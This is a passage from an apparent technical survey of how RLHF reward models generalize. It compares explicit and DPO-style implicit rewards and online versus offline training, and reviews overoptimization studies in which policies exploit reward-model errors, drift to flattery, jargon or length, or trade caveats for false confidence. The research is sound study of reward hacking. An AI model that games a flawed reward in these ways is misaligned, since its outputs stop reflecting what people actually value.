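| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompts and responses | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Translating the prompts removed 9% of the model's accuracy above that level, and translating the responses removed 30%. The larger loss is a concern for RLHF because the policy's responses keep changing during training, while the prompts can stay the same. Bad translations may account for some of the loss, and the study covers only one reward model.

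Wu and Choudhury (2025) tested this explanation more directly in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. They trained reward models on English answers to Reddit questions and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. These models averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 66% for reward models trained on labels in the target language. Wu and Choudhury then added unlabelled text in the target language and changed the training so that a second network could no longer tell from the representations whether a text was in English. Average accuracy rose to 66%. Bringing the two languages' representations together was enough to close the gap, as one would expect if scores carry over through them.

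The same method helped much less when the task changed. A reward model trained on ratings of short argument fragments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of complete student essays. Bringing the representations of fragments and essays together raised the correlation to 0.56, while training on essay ratings gave 0.86. A good essay presumably needs qualities that a fragment can't show, such as an order in which the arguments build on each other, so ratings of fragments contain little information about them.

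### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit reward models, the kind that DPO trains, generalize as well as explicit ones. They trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model, using the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the same Bradley-Terry loss. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

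The tests used 200 new UltraFeedback pairs, with responses that GPT-4.1 had either translated into French and Spanish or paraphrased with as little overlap in wording as possible. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning. The tests also used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, and more mathematics pairs from the RewardMATH dataset. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

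| Test pairs | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models kept about three quarters of their accuracy above chance, and the implicit models kept about half. The explicit model in each pair was more accurate in every comparison on the original and paraphrased responses. Its lead in French is less certain, since an accuracy figure from 200 test pairs has a standard error of about 3 points.

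The implicit models do worse on new wording because their reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is built from the probabilities of particular tokens. Take "yes" and "no" again as one-word responses to a prompt. A training step raises the logit of "yes" (the number from which the model computes that token's probability) and lowers the logit of "no". If the representations stay fixed, the logits of "certainly" and "nope" don't move, so the difference between the rewards for those two words stays at zero however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens remains exactly 50%, while an explicit one can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are well arranged.

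With longer responses, accuracy can fall below chance. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training that makes "yes" more likely after "the answer is" makes "certainly" less likely there. Training that makes "no" less likely after "my judgement" also makes "nope" more likely. When these changes spread to similar contexts, a paraphrase of the good answer loses reward and a paraphrase of the bad answer gains it.

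In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to favor agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. On new phrasings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

Further experiments tested other possible causes of the gap between explicit and implicit reward models. The gap remained when explicit models used the representations of all the tokens in a response rather than just the last, and when implicit models dropped the reference model from the formula. A test on Hamiltonian cycles, a graph puzzle, gave evidence against the idea that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

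On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. The explicit models ranked only 51.3% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, which is close to guessing, even though they had generalized well to paraphrased chat. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The explicit models then ranked 98.8% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly but only 48.7% of the original UltraFeedback pairs. The implicit models ranked 51.5% and 47.5% correctly.

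An explicit reward model can generalize well from one set of mathematics problems to another and still learn nothing useful about chat. The mathematics labels record whether a solution is correct, which does not determine which of two travel recommendations is more helpful. This suggests that labelled data for RLHF needs to cover the standards people use to judge responses, and that gaps in its coverage of wording are less serious.

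These tests measure rankings, not the quality of trained policies. Razin and colleagues suggest that dependence on particular tokens may partly explain why DPO gets weaker results than RLHF, but they didn't test this by training policies.

### Strange text with high scores

Besides paraphrases and translations, which are still fluent, LeVine and colleagues tested text with random words inserted, deleted and replaced. When the responses were lightly damaged, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they were heavily damaged, its confidence fell too, and the two matched better than they had on normal text. Lightly damaged responses were therefore the riskiest. Damaging the prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when only random words were left. The model's scores apparently depended partly on the summary alone, regardless of the post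 it summarized.

Newer and larger reward models are also fragile. *reWordBench* (2025) changes the inputs of an existing test, for instance by paraphrasing them, and measures how far accuracy drops. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), it contains 28 such transformations, and even minor edits cause large drops. One transformation converts the text to speech and back. The drops were similar for small and large models, and for models that output a score and those that write out a judgment. Training a reward model to be robust to paraphrases also made it more robust to the other transformations.

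Researchers can also search for failures instead of choosing the changes in advance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automatically searched for poor responses that are unlike a reward model's training data but still score highly. The search found such responses for three of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench, including Nemotron 340B. Human raters confirmed that most of these responses were worse than ordinary ones.

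A response that got an undeservedly high score from one reward model seldom got one from the others. This would be expected if scores on very unfamiliar text are partly arbitrary, as an untrained value estimate is. Bukharin and colleagues then added some of these responses to the training data as rejected responses. The search succeeded much less often against the new reward models, and policies trained against them kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

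A deliberate search for failures finds the worst cases but doesn't show how often ordinary training would reach them. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained policies for too long in a simulated setting, the policies produced such failures in fewer than one case in ten. Many of the policies' responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

If scores become arbitrary on unfamiliar text, a measure of unfamiliarity could help developers identify scores they shouldn't trust, but the available measures are unreliable. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data and compared their disagreement about a response with its quality, as measured by a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. It was −0.70 for the responses found by the search, where greater disagreement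 tended to accompany lower quality.

Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models are both signs that a reward model may be unreliable, but they can conflict. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports the distance between a response's hidden representation and the average representation of UltraFeedback examples. Policies trained by DPO with a larger $\beta$ wrote responses closer to that average, yet a group of reward models disagreed more about them. Distance from the average is a crude measure, since a response can be near the middle of a varied dataset without resembling anything in it. Disagreement is also not the same as error, so the finding does not show which sign is more reliable.

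### Errors that follow a rule

A reward model can also make errors on responses much like its training data. For example, if labellers chose the longer answer a little more often, the model may learn to add points for length, and it will add them to every long response.

When a reward model's errors vary unpredictably between responses, they push the policy in inconsistent directions and many of them cancel out over thousands of samples, but a learned bonus for length pushes every update towards longer answers. Several reward models trained on the same data will probably all have learned this bonus, so their agreement doesn't show that the score is right. Keeping the policy near the labelled responses limits how long its answers can become but doesn't correct the score. More data wouldn't remove the error either if the new labels had the same imbalance.

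Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of plain and exaggerated responses, with three judgments per pair. Four reward models trained on a popular collection of preference data and three commercial language models evaluated the same pairs.

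The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Human judges often disagree with one another too, so this figure alone doesn't prove a consistent error. On jargon and vagueness, though, the reward models contradicted the majority more than half the time. They had learned to favor something that people disliked, since random scores would contradict the majority only half the time on average and noise is therefore a poor explanation for a higher rate.

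Correlations show the same pattern. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. But a preference for a surface feature isn't always a mistake. The models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, and their choices conflicted with people's only about 15% of the time.

The training data partly explains the reward models' preferences. In 2,500 of its pairs examined by Bharadwaj and colleagues, when only one response contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference compared with that of the reward models. Technical terms may often accompany real expertise in natural responses, and a reward model can't learn from such data which of the two people valued, whereas the rewritten pairs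 separate jargon from expertise.

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated response was always the rejected one. This reduced the rate of conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. New labels aimed at a known error can therefore reduce it, though most of the conflict remained in this case.

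Correcting one feature can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

The experiment compared length penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four runs each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

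Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization moving from one flawed feature to another that correlates with it. The length penalty may also contribute directly. With $\lambda = 4$, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so a policy could learn to omit expressions of doubt just to save tokens. In either case, the response became shorter but less reliable, and someone checking only its length would have judged the correction a success.

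### What accuracy on a fixed test leaves out

Accuracy tests use responses chosen before the policy is trained, but training moves the policy toward whatever responses the reward model overrates. Suppose the reference model writes one kind of worthless response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. Only about 0.2% of random pairs from the reference model include such a response, so the error lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty writes this kind of response 96% of the time.

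Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If one reward model gives three equally common responses scores of 2, 1 and 0 and another gives them 20, 10 and 0, both have the same accuracy. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces the top response 67% of the time under the first model and more than 99.9% of the time under the second, so a mistaken top score does far more harm under the second.

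Both retraining studies show that a reward model may improve with little change in its score on a standard test. Policies could be trained for much longer with the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained, but the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Bharadwaj and colleagues halved the excess preference for exaggerated features, while the RewardBench score stayed about the same.

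Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a set of test responses can show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every test response is known. For example, a common correction measures how strongly scores depend on length in the test responses and subtracts that amount. Measuring the dependence again on the same responses always gives zero. But the optimized policy writes different responses, in which length may go with different qualities, and on those responses the corrected reward can still favor length or favor something else. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to tell whether the bias was removed or relocated.

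They also prove that the outcomes can be distinguished by examining an optimized policy's outputs and tracking features besides the corrected one. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two reference models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. This method detects changes only in the features someone chose to measure, and it requires training a policy or at least selecting the highest-scoring of many samples.

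## Experiments that sample new responses but collect no new labels

Standard RLHF samples new responses during training but relies on preference labels collected beforehand, while plain DPO trains only on a fixed dataset. Both methods can start from the same preferences, so comparing them shows what the sampling contributes.

It isn't obvious that sampling new responses should help, because the policy learns nothing new about the true reward from them, unlike a robot that tries an unlogged action. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, express this puzzle with the data processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. Training a policy through a reward model should therefore do no better than training it on the labels directly.

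### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches using a single loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. Let

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. IPO minimizes $(\beta h - \tfrac12)^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $h = 5$, where training has multiplied the odds by 148. DPO's loss has no such target and keeps falling as $h$ grows.

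One group of policies learned from stored pairs. The other group sampled two new responses at each step, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs chose the better one. IPO doesn't learn a value function, so bootstrapping can't explain a difference between the groups.

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs. The policies and the learned preference model had 770 million parameters each. They measured how often each policy's responses beat those of a fixed policy trained on the gold model's judgments. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model, because a policy that has moved further from it has had more opportunity to improve and to exploit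 errors.

In both groups, win rates first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence, the policies that sampled new responses generally did better, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tuning doesn't explain the advantage, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the fixed-data policies and only one for the policies that sampled.

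### More responses, better responses, larger models

A policy that samples new responses trains on many that the stored dataset doesn't contain. To test whether this wider coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from a sampling run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the sampling run almost exactly, because both runs started from the same weights and processed the same batches. A policy trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original stored data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the sampling run.

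The IPO policy fell short, and the passive robot in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment also did badly, but the IPO policy did not use bootstrapped values. Light shuffling did no harm.

Poor responses in the stored data don't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with a policy that had a high win rate after 4,000 steps of training with sampling, and the gold model labelled them. Policies trained on these pairs were only slightly better than the supervised model and far worse than the policy that generated the pairs.

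Tang and colleagues also varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. Pairing a response from the supervised model with one from an early sampling policy worked better than pairing responses from an early and a late sampling policy. Both sets contrasted responses of different quality, but the first was closer to what the policy being trained would generate. The original pairs were also hard to improve on. The supervised model had been trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses in the datasets, so those pairs were also close to what it would generate.

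These results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Their responses came from ordinary chat models, whereas 4,000 steps of optimization can produce text that the starting model would almost never write. Higher quality may help only while the text stays reasonably close to what the starting model would write.

The loss function mattered more than Tang and colleagues' overall conclusion suggests. When they replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair, sampling still had an advantage on two of three datasets. But shuffled samples worked about as well as fresh ones, so wider coverage could explain the advantage under this loss. Freshness may matter more under IPO because IPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which does little good once the policy has stopped producing them.

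Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters reached higher win rates. On two of three datasets, larger policies also learned nearly as much from shuffled samples as from fresh ones. The gap between training on samples and training on the original stored pairs narrowed more slowly as model size increased, and the experiments don't show whether even larger models would close it.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

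A policy trained with IPO or DPO is also an implicit reward model, so it can rank pairs of responses. Tang and colleagues suspected that the fixed-data policies did worse because they ranked pairs less accurately than a separate preference model. The preference models were more accurate, ranking 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, compared with at most about 70% for the fixed-data policies.

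However, the policies that sampled new responses wrote better ones, even though they ranked slightly fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly. Among the fixed-data policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not tend to have higher win rates.

Training on fixed data repeatedly adjusts the policy to rank the same set of pairs. When training samples new responses, each update changes what the policy generates, so the next pairs come from a new distribution. The policy can therefore generate better responses without learning to rank any fixed set of pairs accurately.

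The probabilities of the stored responses show the same separation between ranking and writing. All the policies became less likely to write the chosen responses, and the drop was largest in fixed-data training. A policy can still rank a pair correctly after such a drop if the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

In theory, the best IPO policy would rank its own responses perfectly if the gold preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. None of the trained policies, including those trained on their own samples, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that all of them were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

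### When sampling should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions the two approaches have the same solutions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. Suppose that DPO's best fit to the labels is $\hat\pi$. The reward model trains on the same labels with the same loss, so its best fit is the same function, $\hat r = \beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives

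$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \hat\pi(y).$$

Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO already found. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but it assumes perfect optimization. With a reference model, it also assumes that the network can express DPO's ideal policy. In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, the network cannot express that policy.

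A small example shows how sampling can help when the main condition fails. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B 1% of the time each, and C and D 49% each. People have compared only A and B, and their choices imply that A is 2 points better. C resembles A and is equally good, and the same is true of D and B.

With $\beta = 1$, DPO can fit the labels by making A 7.4 times as likely as B and leaving C and D at 49% each. If B and D are worth 0, the average quality rises only from 1.00 to 1.02. An explicit reward model might use the resemblance to score C at 2 and D at 0. A policy trained on its own sampled responses with those scores would then write C 86% of the time, raising the average quality to 1.76.

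Both methods use the same labels, but sampling uses them, through the reward model, to score responses the policy often writes. If the reward model had the same form as the policy, it would give C and D equal scores, and sampling would leave each at 49%. In a real network, DPO training on A and B would also change the probabilities of C and D, so the example exaggerates the contrast. But it shows that with perfect optimization, sampling helps only if the reward model generalizes differently from the policy.

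### The gap in summarization

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on summaries of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 preference pairs and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO with the same settings throughout and changed only the training pairs. The reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, with one added layer. The policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair.

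Sampling from the supervised model raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points over DPO on the stored pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. With 600 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both methods used the same number of updates, so that doesn't explain the gap either.

A policy that had already trained on the stored pairs also improved after a round of training on its own samples. It improved even on a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o, which combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference model. The first round of DPO had therefore not reached the optimum that the theorem assumes.

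These policies sampled only once per round, before training began, unlike Tang and colleagues' policies. The 10-to-12-point gain therefore didn't require sampling again after every update.

Another experiment suggests that the original writers of the stored responses were partly responsible. Swamy and colleagues replaced the stored responses with pairs from the supervised model, labelled by GPT-4o. Training with DPO on these pairs did about as well as a first round of sampling. A further round, with samples from the DPO-trained policy, still improved the results.

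Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make the optimization easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. They nearly tripled the number of training pairs by sampling responses to additional prompts, but the win rate barely changed.

### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model may be able to learn which paths are good just from examples in which paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall beat other paths, while a policy has to learn the best direction at every point.

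For text, a policy has to choose each token according to everything that could follow it. With $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the value of token $a_t$ after text $s_t$ is

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \log\sum_{y\,\in\, Y(s_t,a_t)} e^{r(y)},$$

where $Y(s_t,a_t)$ contains every complete response that begins with $s_t$ followed by $a_t$. The reward model only needs $r(y)$ for one finished response. DPO has to learn the more complicated function directly from the preference pairs.

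The two networks may express equally many functions, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If the reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward model, and the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for such models, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that a DPO-like method restricted to the smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF if the networks can express the required functions.

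The experiments support parts of this account. Explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same data, and were also better at choosing the best of several new summaries. Much smaller reward models chose summaries nearly as well as larger ones. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, but it could also mean that the larger models had too few labels to benefit from their size.

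The account also predicts that sampling stops helping when writing is no harder than judging. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, and the gain from sampling shrank to about 1 point. But the models sampled at a low temperature, so 25 attempts at a two-word summary may have contained few distinct answers for the reward model to choose from.

In the other test, the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, and sampling brought no gain. A good judge would need to know the human-written summary for each post, so judging was as complicated as writing. Judging was also nearly impossible to learn for new posts, so a poor reward model is another possible explanation for the result.

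### What the Hamiltonian-cycle test rules out

Razin and colleagues tested a related claim with the puzzle of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be much harder, and no known method does it efficiently for every graph. Each prompt described a graph with such a cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

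Explicit and implicit reward models were trained from Pythia-1B. On new graphs, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%. But when the implicit models were used as policies, they generated no correct cycles, even for graphs from the training data.

Razin and colleagues also prove that this is possible in general. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, an implicit reward model that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one might still solve it only about once in 45,000 attempts.

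The test is evidence against the claim that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately because they must learn to generate good responses in order to recognize them. Swamy and colleagues use a version of this claim to explain why their policies predicted held-out preferences less accurately than explicit reward models did. Razin and colleagues instead propose that implicit reward models are less accurate because their rewards depend more on particular tokens.

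Their test doesn't weaken the claim that training through a reward model produces policies that generate better responses, because they didn't train any policies with the explicit reward models. Sampling might not have helped on this puzzle anyway, since a policy that never generates a correct cycle gives the reward model no correct cycles to reward. The result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking responses accurately doesn't ensure generating good ones.

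### Using the reward model without new samples

If explicit reward models generalize better, some of their advantage might be available without sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this by training an explicit preference model on the stored pairs and using it to adjust the labels of those same pairs. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen response as certainly better. In their method, the target probability that the chosen response is better is

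$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's estimate and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.8 instead of 1.

The adjusted labels combine information across pairs, though they contain no new information from people. A single label doesn't show whether people agree 60% or 95% of the time, but the preference model can estimate this from the labels on similar pairs.

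Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of DPO on new samples, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the explicit model picked the best and worst. The table shows average win rates, including those from tests in which they reversed some training labels.

| Reversed labels | DPO on stored pairs | Stored pairs with adjusted labels | Three rounds of sampling |
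|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

When no labels were reversed, the adjusted labels closed half of the gap between DPO and sampling. Zhang and colleagues describe their method's performance as "comparable" to sampling, which is too generous here, though training took 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. Softening all labels by a fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so the benefit came from the explicit model's estimates for individual pairs. Estimates from an implicit model were less useful than those from an explicit one.

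This is good evidence that the explicit preference model accounts for part of the gap, because the method uses no new responses. The gains were smaller with larger models on AlpacaEval 2. The length-corrected score rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

Sampling from a policy guided by a poor preference model can lower the win rate. With 45% of labels reversed, the win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses favors those with the largest scoring errors, and the method then treats the choice as certain. Training on the adjusted labels instead keeps the model's uncertainty.

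### Stored responses that match fresh ones

An explicit reward model can't fully explain the gap between training on fresh and stored responses, because a gap remains when the same reward model labels both. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either stored responses from other models or fresh samples from its own policy, and scored both with the reward model ArmoRM. Training on fresh samples led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the training method.

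Liu and colleagues then closed the gap without changing the stored responses. They made two changes to DPO, GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked as good or bad:

- Every few steps, they replaced the reference model with the policy from one step earlier.
- They limited each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

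With these changes, training on stored responses matched training on fresh ones for all three methods. For GRPO, it was also more than six times as fast. Updating the reference model produced most of the gain, but closing the gap fully required both changes. In GRPO, the reference model updated this way is the one in the probability ratio and is separate from the fixed model that anchors the KL penalty.

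Liu and colleagues theorize that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people think the model is to write them, and that fresh samples come closer to this than stored ones. They take their description of how people perceive probabilities from experiments with monetary gambles, and acknowledge that it may not transfer to text. Their results support the training changes more directly than they support the theory.

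The changes also make it harder to tell what caused the original gap. Liu and colleagues' online methods update the reference model during training, while ordinary DPO on stored data keeps it fixed, so the two differed in more than the responses they trained on. Unlike Tang and colleagues' comparison, this one did not hold KL divergence from the original model constant, so some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from that model.

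Training on the quarter of stored responses that were least likely under the starting model gave significantly worse results, even with both changes. Those responses had a geometric mean token probability of about 36% to 70%. Since other stored data worked, Tang and colleagues' conclusion that sampling from the current policy is fundamentally necessary is too strong, but how likely the responses are under the model still matters.

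In semi-online training, the policy generates a large batch of responses only occasionally. Liu and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A program checked the answers, so the rewards for new samples were correct and the experiment isolates the effect of using old samples. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it sampled every 64 steps instead of every step, although the total number of samples stayed the same. With the two changes, sampling every 64 steps gave the same final accuracy (59.3%) as sampling every step.

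The acceptable delay depended on the method. Updating the reference model at every step caused training to collapse on mathematics, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked well. On open-ended instructions, updating it at every step had worked.

### Which explanations survive

The evidence best supports two compatible explanations. Explicit reward models generalize from the stored labels to other responses better than policies do, and policies learn more from responses close to their own. Zhang and colleagues isolated the first effect by keeping the stored responses and changing only the labels. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model for both kinds of data and still found a gap, so the first effect can't explain the whole gap.

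Explicit reward models may generalize better because judging is simpler than writing, or because implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. Swamy and colleagues' two-word test slightly favors the first explanation. The gap nearly disappears in that test, which dependence on tokens alone wouldn't predict, since short summaries also contain unfamiliar words. A more convincing test would vary how hard the writing is while keeping response length and reward model accuracy the same.

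Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data are evidence against the view that sampling helps only by providing more varied responses. They don't rule out Song and colleagues' coverage argument, because IPO on shuffled pairs doesn't measure KL divergence on the policy's own samples. But Swamy and colleagues point out that adding this measurement to DPO didn't fully close the gap with RLHF.

Even where sampling helps, it doesn't keep the reward model accurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the policies' responses moved away from the stored pairs as the policies trained on their own samples, which made the preference model less accurate on those responses.

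## Experiments that apply offline RL remedies to RLHF

Offline reinforcement learning has established ways to limit the damage from value estimates learned on too little data. Designers can restrict the policy to actions that the logged data supports, reweight that data to match the new policy's behavior, or lower estimates that the data leaves uncertain. Researchers have built versions of each for language models. If RLHF fails for the same reason as offline reinforcement learning, these remedies should help it too.

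Offline RL remedies can only help if the stored labels contain enough information. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish two explanations of overoptimization. The labelled data may cover too few alternatives for any algorithm to succeed, or existing algorithms may make poor use of the data. They think results from offline reinforcement learning support the second explanation, because cautious algorithms there have guarantees that ordinary ones lack.

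### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the gold-model setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They measured a policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and is back to its starting level at 55. Larger reward models and more labelled pairs reduced the decline. Huang and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that a KL penalty doesn't make a policy cautious enough about uncertain rewards.

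Later work found a similar decline in methods without a separate reward model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and several of its variants reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. DPO never scores a new response, so it can't exploit a reward model in the usual way, but its loss can let probability move to responses outside the data, as Song and colleagues' coverage argument describes.

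The decline also appears without a gold reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO against a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4o compare the policy's responses after 79 and 158 steps. The learned reward kept rising, but GPT-4o preferred the earlier policy 52.6% of the time.

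### Keeping to tokens that the data supports

Levine and colleagues argued that a constraint should rule out actions outside the data instead of charging for every departure from the behavior policy. Dai and colleagues' algorithm BSPO, short for behavior-supported policy optimization, does this for each token. It uses an estimate, $\hat\mu(a\mid s)$, of how likely each next token was in the responses of the preference dataset. The training target for a token's value is

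$$\begin{cases} r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \hat\mu(a\mid s) > 0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible return. The constraint depends on the text in the data, whoever wrote it, so it resembles a constraint to the behavior policy more closely than the usual KL penalty does. It also costs the policy nothing to move far from the reference model while it keeps to supported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that the idealized algorithm improves the policy until it is the best of those that use only supported tokens.

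In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model generated one of them only 1% of the time. If nobody had labelled that response and its tokens were unsupported, BSPO would give them the minimum value instead of using the false score of 5. If people had labelled it many times, it would keep its correct score of 3, with no penalty for being rare under the reference model.

To estimate $\hat\mu$, Dai and colleagues kept the reward model's original next-token output and added a new output for the score. They trained both together on the preference data, and the extra task hardly affected the accuracy of the scores. But a language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every token would count as supported.

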